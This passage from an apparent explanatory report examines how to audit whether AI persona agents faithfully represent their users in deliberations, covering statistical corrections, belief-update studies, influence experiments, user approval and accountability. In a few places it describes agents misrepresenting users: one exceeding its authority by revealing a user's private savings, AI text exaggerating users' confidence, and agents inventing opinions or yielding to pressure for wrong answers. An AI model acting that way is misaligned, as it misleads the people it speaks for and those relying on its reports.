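In the audit, 71% of the agents and 61% of the users are in favour, so the correction is minus 10 points. Applying it to the 70% of all agents who are in favour gives an estimate of 60% for all users. This is one point lower than the 61% among audited users because the lottery drew slightly too many agents in favour, and the formula allows for that.

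The method doesn't require the agents to be accurate. If they all voted in favour, the first part would be 100% and the correction would be minus 39 points. The estimate would then be 61%, the same as the share of audited users in favour, so the agents would have added no information but wouldn't have distorted the result.

### When the agents add precision

How much the agents contribute depends on how well their answers correlate with those of their own users. In this audit the correlation is 0.57, and the formula reduces the margin of error from 4.8 points with the users' answers alone to 4.3. If the correlation were 0.2 and the agents' answers varied as much as the users', the same formula would widen the margin to about 6 points, and the operator would do better to ignore the agents.

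To prevent this, statisticians multiply the agents' answers in both parts of the formula by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves only the human answers. Wang and colleagues explain that, with the best weight and a very large number of agents, the variance of the estimate falls by at most the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2 the reduction is 4%, so 400 human answers give the precision of about 417. In most of their own experiments the correlations were near zero, so the twins added almost no precision.

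The correction can still help somebody who would otherwise rely on the agents alone. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found that uncorrected simulations of three surveys were consistently biased, and that a small set of human answers reduced the bias to below 5%. With 1,000 human answers available, using 60 to 80% of them for the correction worked best.

Those answers must not also have been used to build the agents. Song and colleagues call this mistake double-dipping. Agents look more accurate on the answers used to build them than they are on new ones, so the margin of error comes out too small. Giving the agents the audited answers afterwards is a sensible way to improve them, but the operator then needs new answers for the next audit.

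A correction for opinions held before a discussion may also be wrong for decisions made after one. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) applies the method to group decisions by pairing simulated groups with human groups that faced the same task under the same conditions. To correct the outcome of a deliberation between agents this way, an operator would need some users to deliberate in person.

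### Why the correction can't repair an agent

Prediction-powered inference corrects the total by adding a single number to it. In the example, that number is minus 10 points, because 60 agents wrongly voted in favour and 20 wrongly voted against. These errors partly cancel, so the correction is only 10 points even though 20% of the agents were wrong. The correction would have been the same if 180 agents had voted wrongly, 110 in favour and 70 against.

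The operator now has the real answers of the 80 audited users whose agents were wrong, and can replace those agents' votes. About 1,920 of the 9,600 users outside the audit probably also have an agent that disagrees with them, but the correction does not identify which ones.

An operator might try to make the individual votes fit the corrected total by switching 1,000 randomly chosen agents from in favour to against. The agents would then split 60 to 40, matching the estimate for the users. But only 60 of the 284 audited agents in favour, about 21%, were wrong, so the switch would correct about 211 votes and make about 789 correct votes wrong. Agreement between agents and users would fall from 80% to about 74%.

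More careful corrections have the same limit. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used a sample of human answers to correct the twins' average error on each personality question. This nearly eliminated the difference between the twins' average trait scores and people's, but had little effect on the correlation between individual twins and their humans. Adding the same amount to every twin's answer to a question can't change which twins score higher than others. The tenant's agent can learn from such a correction that tenants in general are less keen on the lift than their agents suggested, but it can learn what she thinks only from her.

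### Users who decline the audit

Users chosen by lottery can still decline to answer, and this can bias the audit however large the sample is. Suppose the operator draws 400 users and only 200 reply, and 88% of their agents agree with them. If only 72% of the other 200 agents would have agreed with their users, the correct figure is 80%, and the audit has overestimated fidelity by eight percentage points.

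Somebody who hardly uses the platform has probably told her agent little about herself and may also ignore a request to check it. Users who distrust their agents might refuse out of annoyance, or they might reply more often than others to complain. If they reply more often, the audit would underestimate fidelity.

Even willing participants drop out. Toubia and colleagues started with 2,509 people who completed the first wave and were offered payment for each wave, with a bonus for finishing all four. The final sample had 2,058 people, 18% fewer. The benchmark of human consistency in Twin-2K-500 therefore describes people reliable enough to come back three times.

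Prediction-powered inference doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the pairs with human answers are a random subset of all the pairs. Song and colleagues show that if the chance of replying depends on the missing answer, every method they compare gives a biased estimate, including one that uses only the human answers. In the example above, the operator would correct the totals using the errors of the 200 agents whose users replied, which might be quite unlike the other agents' errors.

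The operator should publish the response rate and the range of accuracy that is possible given that rate. If half the sampled users reply and 88% of their agents are right, then between 44% and 94% of all the sampled agents are right, because the agents of those who did not reply could all be wrong or all be right. Reminders and payment would narrow the range by bringing in more replies.

Weighting may help more here than in a comparison of users with the public, because the operator has records even on users who don't reply. These show how much each user has told her agent, when she last logged in and how her agent voted. If users who had told their agents little replied half as often as others, each of their replies could count double. The weighted result would be right only if, among users with similar records, the agents of those who didn't reply were as faithful as the agents of those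 who did.

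## Whether an agent argues and changes its mind as its user would

A paired test held before a meeting shows what an agent will say when the meeting starts. But much of what matters in a citizens' assembly happens later, when members hear evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds.

Suppose the tenant's agent arrives at the committee with her real opinion, that she prefers higher rent to a single charge. An engineer then explains that repairing the old lift would cost a third as much as replacing it. Had the tenant been there, she might have changed her mind, asked how long the repair would last, or decided that she didn't trust the engineer. Members of an assembly hear the engineer themselves, so no one has to predict their reactions, but the agent has to react as the tenant would have to something she has never heard.

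Agents that start with their users' exact opinions can still misrepresent them by changing their minds when their users would not. Suppose 100 agents start with their users' real opinions, 60 in favour of a proposal and 40 against. The evidence would change the minds of ten users on each side, but the agents that change are ten chosen at random from each side. The totals are still 60 to 40 for both users and agents, so a distribution test would not detect the errors. On average, though, only about 68 agents now agree with their users, compared with 80 if no agent had changed its mind.

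Those stubborn agents would be right about all 80 users who keep their views and wrong about all 20 who change them, so a tester should score the two groups separately. That requires knowing which users would have changed their views. The users were absent, so the operator has to show a random sample of them the same evidence and then ask for their views again.

Platforms don't do this routinely. Low and colleagues note that deliberation is supposed to change people's preferences as well as add them up, and that Habermolt leaves most of that change to the agents. Sometimes the agents don't do it either. They rank candidate statements, but when a new one appears, Habermolt puts it in the middle of each earlier participant's ranking until that participant's agent next reviews it, even if the user would have loved or hated it.

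### Predicting a change of mind

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a paired test of this kind. They asked 391 people in the UK for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on a topic, gave their opinion again on a five-point scale, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then repeated the task in the role of each participant, given that person's demographics, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and real starting opinion.

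For five of the six models, the final opinions were not systematically too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that comparison. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias, about a hundredth of a point, yet its answers differed from those of the humans it represented by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error of the six. The smallest error was Gemini 3 Flash's, at 0.64 points.

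The models changed their opinions more often than people did, but in smaller steps. A model's ranking of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with that of the person it was simulating (between −0.04 and 0.02). People disagreed with one another about which comments were convincing, whereas a model tended to favour the same ones whichever person it was simulating. Such an agent would react to the engineer in much the same way for every tenant in the building.

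All six models did badly when they also had to guess the starting opinion. Pohl and colleagues worry that this makes long simulated discussions unreliable, because each round starts from the opinions the model produced in the round before. They call the result simulation drift, but they tested only one round and did not measure it.

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared the two abilities. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, and asked how particular facts would change their views, for example what they would think of surveillance cameras if the footage were kept for only two days. Models had to infer people's current views from the interviews and predict their answers to the hypothetical questions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of the person's answer on a five-point scale, or two points on a ten-point scale.

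| Source of the answers | Current view | View after a new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The same people, asked again two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

In predicting people's current views, the best model closed about 62% of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency, but it closed only 38% in predicting how their views changed. The human consistency figures come from just 13 people, so these percentages are rough. Giving models more of the interview tended to improve their predictions of current views but made almost no difference to their predictions of changes. An interview on a different topic was far less useful for both kinds of prediction, which suggests that agents relying on a general memory of their user may predict poorly.

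Here the models predicted too little change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time about whether a person's view would change. When it correctly predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

One study found models too ready to change their minds, and the other found them too reluctant. The tasks differed, since one used other people's arguments and the other used hypothetical facts, but the choice of model also matters. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested eight models on whether an argument would change a person's mind and found only slight agreement with the human answers. Some models were too resistant, some too receptive and some too neutral. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents were on average highly susceptible to the rest of their group, but Qwen2.5 agents kept their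 own positions more than the others did. Instructions also matter. The simulated Korean citizens in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* changed sides much less often when the instructions restated their starting positions.

An operator could therefore adjust the instructions until 20% of agents change sides, as 20% of people do. As with the ten random agents on each side, this would match how many people change sides but not which ones. Richer personal data might help identify who would change. Most of the evidence so far comes from fairly thin profiles. For example, *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) built twins of 341 people from demographic and personality data and found that the twins' beliefs changed in systematically different ways from the humans'.

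### From a clone to a representative

Perhaps an agent doesn't have to react exactly as its user would, as long as the meeting reaches the same outcome. Jarrett and colleagues give three definitions of equivalence, each looser than the last.

In the paper's notation, *x* is the situation at some point in the discussion, including everything said so far, and *u* is what the participants say next. The users' real behaviour is π\*, which gives the probability of each *u* in each *x*, and π is the behaviour of the group with agents in it. A decision procedure τ, such as a vote or a mediator who drafts a joint statement, turns what the participants say into the next situation and eventually into an outcome ω.

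The strictest definition is a digital clone, which would say everything its user would say, with the same probability, in every situation:

π(*u* | *x*) = π\*(*u* | *x*) for all *x* and *u*

Jarrett and colleagues think this definition is too strict because it covers style as well as content. If the tenant would say "I can't afford that" and her agent says "The cost is too high for her", the agent is not a clone, but the committee may well treat the two remarks alike. Evaluating agents by this definition also means judging each reply in isolation, although an agent that is almost a clone may make small errors that grow as other participants respond to them.

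The second definition looks one step ahead. Let *Q* be any way of putting a value on a situation and what people say in it. The group with agents is equivalent if, after every step, it has the same expected value as the real group:

E[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′)] under π = E[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′)] under π\*

*x*′ and *u*′ are the next situation and the next remarks, and the equation must hold for every procedure and every *Q* under consideration. This is still very strict, because *Q* can assign different values to the tenant's two sentences about cost based on wording alone, even if they lead to the same decision. If every conceivable procedure is also included, only a clone of the user can pass the test.

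The third definition requires only that the final outcomes have the same expected value for each participant. Agents may then phrase things however they like, provided that the wording makes no difference to the result. Jarrett and colleagues turn this into a measure of how far a group with agents, π̃, departs from the real group:

representativity(π\*, π̃) = max over τ and *Q* of *L*( E[*Q*(ω)] under π\* and τ, E[*Q*(ω)] under π̃ and τ )

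*L* measures how far apart the two sets of expected values are. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and 0 means the agents are perfect representatives. Because *L* takes the maximum, the score depends on the procedure and the valuation for which the agents do worst.

### Five voters

A small vote shows why the worst case matters. Four people support a proposal and one opposes it. The dissenter sends an agent, which wrongly votes in favour. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 to a voter who wanted it and 0 to a voter who didn't.

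Under majority rule, the proposal would have passed by four votes to one if the dissenter had voted, and it passes by five to none when the agent votes instead. Nobody's payoff changes, so the discrepancy is 0 and the agent appears to represent the dissenter perfectly, even though it got the dissenter's opinion backwards. If the proposal needs everyone's consent, the dissenter would have blocked it, but the agent's vote lets it pass. The dissenter's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the other four people's payoffs rise from 0 to 1.

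An average over many procedures could hide this error. If unanimity were one of 100 rules and the wrong vote made no difference under the other 99, the average discrepancy would be 0.01, while the maximum would be 1. The difference matters to a user who doesn't know which rule her agent will face or whether her vote will be decisive.

The result still depends on which procedures the tester includes. If majority rule is the only one, the dissenter's agent passes, and so does a set of agents in which two tenants with opposite views have swapped agents. The tester could also add a rule for each voter under which that voter alone decides. Every wrong vote would then change an outcome, and for a single vote the measure would become a paired test.

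An operator might argue that only the rule actually in use matters, which is reasonable for a single decision but makes an agent's success depend on the other people in the group. The tenant's agent could count as representative one week and not the next without having changed. For example, if it made the same mistake in a group where two of five users supported the proposal and three opposed it, the mistake would give the proposal a majority.

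Accurate prediction of each step doesn't guarantee an accurate outcome either. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) used simple statistical models to predict opinions in networks of language-model agents. Information about neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of individual agents in all 16 settings, but how much it helped to forecast the group depended on the conditions. The study simulated agents rather than people, but in both cases a model's errors can spread once it has to work from its own earlier predictions.

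### An experiment with consensus statements

Jarrett and colleagues then trained agents for a procedure that real groups had used. In earlier sessions, groups of three to five people in the UK had each considered a political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. Each participant wrote an opinion, and a language model acting as mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on. Participants then critiqued the draft without seeing one another's critiques, and the mediator revised it.

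The data covered 1,662 such discussions with 2,290 people. The agents replaced only the participants' critiques. Each agent received the draft, the participant's opinion on the question, and that person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion- and 30-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, on 1,332 discussions. They tested both on the other 330, which involved different people and questions.

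One participant accepted the tax in their critique but warned that wealthy people would leave if it were too severe. The smaller fine-tuned agent agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The larger one agreed but added that the tax should not drive people out of the country. The smaller agent left out this reservation, which would be the participant's main contribution in an assembly.

Both fine-tuned models gave the real critiques a higher probability than the untuned versions did. What people had written on other questions helped the agents much more than information about people's demographics did. The researchers also had the mediator revise its drafts using the agents' critiques, and used a separate model to predict how much each participant would agree with the result. Predicted agreement was significantly lower with untuned agents' critiques than with people's own, but there was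 little or no loss with fine-tuned agents.

In another comparison, a larger language model judged the revised statements against those produced from the real critiques. The score was 13% below the ceiling when an untuned 1-billion-parameter agent replaced one person, and 30% below when untuned agents replaced the whole group. The larger fine-tuned agents did notably better than the others when they replaced everybody, but all the agents scored about the same when they replaced only one person.

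Jarrett and colleagues suggest that this is because the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ greatly from the rest. A bad agent therefore went unnoticed, much as the dissenter's wrong vote did under majority rule. If an agent left out its user's unusual objection, the statement might be no different, since the mediator might have ignored the objection anyway.

The experiment shows that training on individuals can produce better stand-ins for one step of one procedure. It is a much weaker test than the definition requires, because it used a single mediator and average scores rather than the worst case over many procedures. The agents also had the participant's opinion on the question under discussion, so they could often repeat a concern instead of predicting a new one. No participant said whether an agent's critique or the resulting statement was acceptable. Jarrett and colleagues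 acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest basis for claiming fidelity, and say that they trained the agents for simulation, not to replace people in real decisions.

### Influence in a discussion among agents

Agents that state their users' opinions correctly may still differ in how much they affect the result. Anthis and colleagues studied this with a system they call pluralistic agents. Each agent interviews its user with an opening question and two follow-ups. The agents then discuss the topic under aliases, each sending one message per round. After every round, another agent called the Policy Writer drafts or revises a policy to reflect the discussion.

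The agents' instructions allow an agent to change the position it argues for if that suits its user, particularly if the discussion disproves the user's reasons. But they forbid it to say that the user has changed her mind or to accept a proposal for her. These rules keep the record from attributing decisions to the user that she didn't make, but the model still has to predict what would have convinced her.

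In the first experiments, the agents wrote open-ended rules for groups of AI agents working together. Language models played the users from written character sketches. These simulated personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, but they also found it 69% of the time in the policy of a group they had no part in. Because the personas were so easily satisfied, high satisfaction was weak evidence that an agent had achieved anything.

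Anthis and colleagues switched to a task with real conflict, in which each group divided a budget among four priorities. They ran 5,947 five-agent discussions on six topics in AI safety. They randomly varied the length of an agent's messages, how cooperative it was, whether it argued from logic or emotion, whether it stated its persona's preferred percentages, when it spoke and which model it ran on.

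They scored influence as 100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points, between the budget the persona wanted and the group's final budget. If a persona wanted to split the money 40–30–20–10 and the group chose 30–30–20–20, the distance would be 10 and the score 90. A persona with ordinary preferences can score well without influencing anybody, but because they assigned the instructions at random, differences in average scores show the effect of the instructions.

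Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later in the round. Arguing more logically made no significant difference. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions among five Gemini models and found the same pattern. A persona's score was 75.0 for its own group's budget and 68.8 for other groups' budgets on the same topic. Taking part through an agent therefore raised the score by about 6.2 points. The table compares this with the difference the instructions made.

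| Difference between agents | Gain in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of about 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Preferred percentages stated instead of no numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

The first two figures assume that the effect is the same at every point of the scale. None of these gains is large on a 100-point scale, but the gain from telling an agent to write at length was more than half the gain from having an agent in the discussion at all.

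A set of agents can therefore be perfectly representative and still give its users unequal weight. Suppose the 40 tenants have to divide a repair budget. Half want to spend most of it on the heating and have told their agents to argue at length. The other half want to spend most of it on the lift and have asked for short messages. Every agent states its tenant's real preference, so the set passes both a distribution test and a paired test, but the final budget will probably favour the heating.

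Human groups have this problem too. Anthis and colleagues cite research showing that speaking time often depends on status and gender, which is why their system uses aliases and gives each agent one message per round. They also suggest speaking budgets, which would give each agent a limited number of turns to use at any time. An operator could also fix the length of messages or end with a vote in which every user counts once. In a later experiment with 746 participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that somebody could manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

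Equal influence may conflict with fidelity, though. At the highest level of cooperativeness, the instructions encourage an agent to voice agreement, propose compromises and openly change its position. An open-minded user might behave this way, and in this system it would reduce her influence. Under the outcome-based definition, a faithful agent for a shy tenant should achieve only what she would have achieved herself. If it argued better than she could and won her a larger share of the budget, it would fail the test even though it had helped her. She might not object, but her neighbours could fairly ask why her agent should have more effect on the budget than she would have had.

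### What users tell their agents

Once agents affect decisions, users have a reason to think about what to tell them. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analysed this as a game between two people. Each has a preferred position θ, and the model starts from a general assumption μ about what people want. The more a user reveals, the closer her agent's expected position moves to her own:

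agent's expected position = λ × θ + (1 − λ) × μ

The weight λ rises from 0 if she reveals nothing to 1 if she reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each user wants a decision near her own preference but also wants to avoid the effort of explaining herself, so she minimises

(θ − decision)² + cost of revealing

Suppose two tenants have to choose a temperature for the laundry room. Both want 21 degrees, but the model assumes that people want 18. With the simple functions that Chen and colleagues use for their numerical examples, each tenant does best to reveal two-thirds of the information. Both agents then ask for 20 degrees and the room is set to that, although the tenants would have chosen 21 if they had met. Each tenant has saved some effort by relying on the other.

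If one tenant wants 21 degrees and the other wants 15, each reveals about 89%, because every detail the other gives moves the temperature away from the one they want. The errors in their agents' positions cancel, and the result is 18 degrees, the same as they would have reached in person. People who disagree therefore get more accurate agents than people who agree.

Chen and colleagues analyse only two users, but the same calculation gives a worse result for larger groups. Eight tenants who all want 21 degrees would each reveal a third of the information and end up with 19. With 18 or more tenants, nobody would find it worthwhile to tell their agent anything, and the temperature would be set to the model's default of 18. Real users may be more forthcoming, since some people enjoy giving their opinions. The finding that nobody reveals everything follows from an assumption that full disclosure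 is infinitely burdensome. The incentive to leave the explaining to others is more plausible, and it could make a large set of agents move towards the model's default even if the agents work correctly.

Agents may still be worthwhile under these conditions. Chen and colleagues find that when attending in person takes enough effort, the time agents save can make up for a less accurate decision.

Users in this model can withhold information but can't lie. In practice, a tenant who wants 21 degrees and expects her neighbour's agent to ask for 15 could tell her own agent that she wants 27, because the average of 27 and 15 is 21. In a similar strategy in the influence experiment, some personas told their agents to wait for the first draft and then ask for more than the persona wanted, for example 100% for a priority when the persona wanted 60% and the draft gave it 40%. These agents had more influence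 than agents that stated no numbers. Compared with agents that gave the persona's true numbers, they had less influence in the main experiment and about the same in the Gemini experiment. Exaggeration therefore had no advantage over honesty when a model weighed the arguments, though it would under a rule that averages the requests.

Exaggeration also makes a paired test harder to interpret. If the tenant wants 21 degrees but has told her agent that she wants 27, the agent will ask for 27. When the operator audits the agent and asks the tenant what she wants, she may say 27 again in case her reply affects the temperature. The two answers would then match, and the audit would record the agent as faithful even though it didn't ask for the temperature she wants.

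## The user's authority, approval and correction

Suppose the tenant's sister can predict 19 of the tenant's next 20 answers. If the sister went to the committee meeting unasked and voted in the tenant's name, the committee should refuse the vote, even if the tenant would have voted the same way, because knowing what someone wants doesn't give you permission to act for her. A persona agent also needs its user's permission, and no score on a distribution test or a paired test can provide it.

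### Where an agent's authority comes from

An assembly member doesn't need a mandate from any particular person. The electrician from the mountain village has a seat because the lottery selected her and she agreed to serve. Another electrician can criticise her vote, but he can't complain that she cast it in his name.

The user of a persona agent can make that complaint, because the agent acts for her, in Pitkin's sense, and in her name. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) treat the ability to authorise a representative and hold it accountable as fundamental to representation. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, they propose agents that would vote on behalf of people who own shares through investment funds. Shareholders would ideally hear how their agent had voted and why, and could correct its understanding of what they want.

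Authorisation can come with instructions. The tenant might let her agent vote on the lift but not on the rent, or forbid it to mention her savings. If the agent revealed them to win an argument about the lift, it would have exceeded its authority even if it voted as she wished. A paired test of votes would not detect this.

Approving every action in advance would take up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. Most participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026) said they would rather give general consent to further uses of their agents, then hear about specific uses and be able to opt out. That seems reasonable, provided the notice arrives before the decision is final and the user reads it.

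The tenant can authorise an agent to speak for her, but her neighbours may not want to bargain with software, so the committee still has to decide whether to admit agents. And if the agent misunderstands her, its vote will misrepresent her even though she authorised it.

### Approval as validation

Perhaps the operator should ask users whether their agents represent them well. Nobody is better placed to judge, and a user can notice things that a multiple-choice test leaves out. The tenant might see that her agent chose the right way to pay for the lift but dropped her condition that the increase must end after ten years. She might also accept a compromise she would never have come up with on her own.

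Anthis and colleagues collected such judgements from 746 people in the United States. Each participant went through three ways of dividing an AI safety budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using simulated interviews for the other viewpoints.

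Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10, giving direct discussion an average of 7.6, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said.

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The table gives the advantage over the single AI in standardised units. The last two percentages follow from the effects the researchers report.

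| Measure | Agents | Direct discussion | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness questionnaire after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction when comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction ratings during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The agents did not differ significantly from direct discussion on fairness. This is a good result for them, since many people would expect a process to feel less fair when they are absent from it.

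Most participants still preferred to take part themselves, and doubts about accuracy don't seem to explain why. When the researchers controlled for how accurately participants thought their agents had represented them, the gap in satisfaction hardly changed. One participant wrote that "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

The experiment is weaker evidence about fidelity. Before each process, participants stated how they would divide the budget, and the agent that interviewed them could see their answers. Inferring an opinion from an old conversation is much harder. Participants with less cooperative agents also more strongly preferred using agents to direct discussion. Less cooperative agents argue harder and tend to have more influence, so satisfaction may partly reflect how forcefully an agent pressed its user's case.

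The direct discussion also differed from an assembly because the participant was the only human in it. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among people, but none of them had tried such a discussion in the experiment.

### When users approve of inaccurate agents

Fell compared what people thought of their agents with how the agents answered new questions. The study had 12 participants in the UK and was about home energy, on which few people have settled views. Each participant completed a survey about their values, personality, home and circumstances, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of that person. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, the participant corrected the description and then compared their own answers to three energy scenarios with the agent's. If the answers differed significantly, the model revised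 the description using the participant's comments, and the agent answered again.

Afterwards, participants and agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But on whether to support the proposals, the agents ranged from almost complete disagreement with their users to full agreement. An operator can't identify the accurate agents from ratings that vary so little.

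The agents expressed strong views more often than people did, and they never chose a neutral answer, which people sometimes did. One scenario proposed charging electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the user against. Users worried about needing the car urgently, whereas the agents talked about the benefits for the grid. No user could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

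Fell calls the process that produced this confidence an "overtrust engine". Participants had tested their agents on only a few scenarios, and they usually saw a wrong answer replaced by a better one. They may also have taken general statements for personal ones, as horoscope readers do (the Barnum effect). People tend to like things they helped to make, and to like flattering descriptions of themselves. One participant rejected a proposal for automated control of appliances, then decided after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to third-party control.

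That participant may have understood their own view better. Fell acknowledges that opinions on unfamiliar subjects change, so the later survey is not a fixed record of what participants really thought. The study also had no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to design it, so it can't establish that co-design caused the overtrust, and 12 people are too few to estimate how common overtrust is. The study does show that people can be very satisfied with an agent after a process that gives them little chance to discover its mistakes.

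People in a much larger experiment were similarly willing to approve what an AI wrote for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each participant, based on their rating of the proposal, their list of reasons or their own paragraph. Participants could edit the model's version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

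Other people then read both versions without knowing who or what had written them. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views look more extreme. In a follow-up experiment, warning people about such effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it.

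The writers' own paragraphs aren't a perfect standard either, because people don't always express themselves well. But if the agents of all 40 tenants sounded more certain than the tenants were, the committee could conclude that nobody was willing to compromise, even though every tenant had approved her agent's words.

Users can also approve of the wrong behaviour. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested chat assistants given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, an assistant told to put accuracy before agreement was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the same model without special instructions. Yet people who used the more accurate assistant rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The study didn't test agents that represent their users, but an agent that told the tenant "you haven't given me enough information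 to vote" might well be rated lower than one that confidently made up an opinion.

### Why silence is not assent

An operator might rely on users to complain when something is wrong. On Habermolt, users can edit an opinion, withdraw it or ask the agent to rewrite it at any time. Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the platform had ever revised one.

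Agents can join discussions without their users, who may not know about most of those discussions. The other 83 users may therefore have made no corrections because they didn't see their agents' mistakes, rather than because there were none. Suppose agents submit 100 opinions, of which 20 are wrong, and users read ten at random and correct every mistake they find. On average, they will correct two. Of the 98 uncorrected opinions, 80 are right. That is about 82%, barely more than the 80% that were right before any corrections.

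Habermolt sends users a weekly email about one of their agent's recent actions. A language model compares the actions the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's stored memory of her and picks the one most likely to misrepresent her. Like any check against the agent's own memory, this will miss mistakes in the memory itself, and the email will then probably draw the user's attention to a different action.

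People can read an opinion wrongly attributed to them and not notice the mistake. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They didn't notice 91% of the time, and some even praised the rejected response. Those texts were unfamiliar and unimportant to them, but in earlier experiments that Wu cites, researchers altered people's answers to moral and political questions, and people noticed only a third to a half of the changes. The tenant would probably notice if her agent accepted a rent increase she opposed, but she might not notice if it reversed her opinion on a question she had barely considered.

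Some users object and then give up. Low and colleagues examined 12 cases in which a user told the agent what was wrong with an opinion. Nine ended with a saved revision and three without one. In one of those three, the user had pointed out that central planning failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user abandoned the rewrite. A record of saved revisions would not show this objection.

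The successful corrections often made an opinion less absolute. One user changed the description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and others added considerations the agent had left out. This fits Röttger and colleagues' finding that AI makes people sound more extreme. The corrections can't show how often agents exaggerate in this way, because about half of them followed an email about opinions the researchers had picked as particularly risky.

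A correction may also come too late. On Habermolt, editing the memory changes what the agent writes in future, but opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are. The platform also doesn't distinguish between a user who is correcting a mistake and one who has changed her mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user which it is. A mistake should count against the agent and might justify reopening a decision, whereas a change of mind usually shouldn't. If the committee has already signed the contract for the lift, editing the memory won't be enough for the tenant. She needs to have received the agent's intended vote in time to stop it, and to know whom she can ask for a review.

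### Participation and accountability

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions that go beyond individual approval. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use simulations without accountability. The paper concerns models of whole populations, but all three conditions are relevant to agents that speak for individual users.

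A user who talks to her agent has already participated in some sense. Luo and colleagues distinguish consultative participation, in which people comment on what others have built, from constitutive participation, in which they help set the terms. If the landlord chose the questions, the model and the voting rule, and then asked tenants to review their agents' statements, the tenants' participation would be consultative. For it to be constitutive, they would also have to help decide which questions agents may vote on, what counts as a mistake, and whether to use agents at all.

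For accountability, Luo and colleagues want a record of who made each important choice, validation that isn't controlled by the party commissioning the simulation, and a formal way for affected people to contest the result. In the tenants' building, the landlord shouldn't run the audit of agents that vote on the rent. Someone also has to be responsible for an agent's mistakes. Otherwise the landlord can blame the platform, the platform can blame the model, and the model's developer can point out that the tenant approved her agent.

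The condition about marginalised groups covers a problem that individual approval would miss. If agents regularly misstate the views of tenants who speak another language at home, each tenant may see only one slightly odd statement and let it pass. Luo and colleagues would check such a simulation against the community's own reports and state prominently which groups it cannot represent.

### Taking part or sending an agent

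Even an accurate, authorised and accountable agent can be the wrong thing to use. DemocracyNext's *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection, arguing that an assembly is valuable partly because its members practise seven abilities, including examining their own views, listening and reaching a shared judgement. It compares these abilities to muscles, which weaken without use. A person who sends an agent practises none of them. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* makes a similar argument using Tocqueville's defence of juries. Judges may be quicker and make fewer legal errors, but serving on a jury teaches people to take responsibility for a decision.

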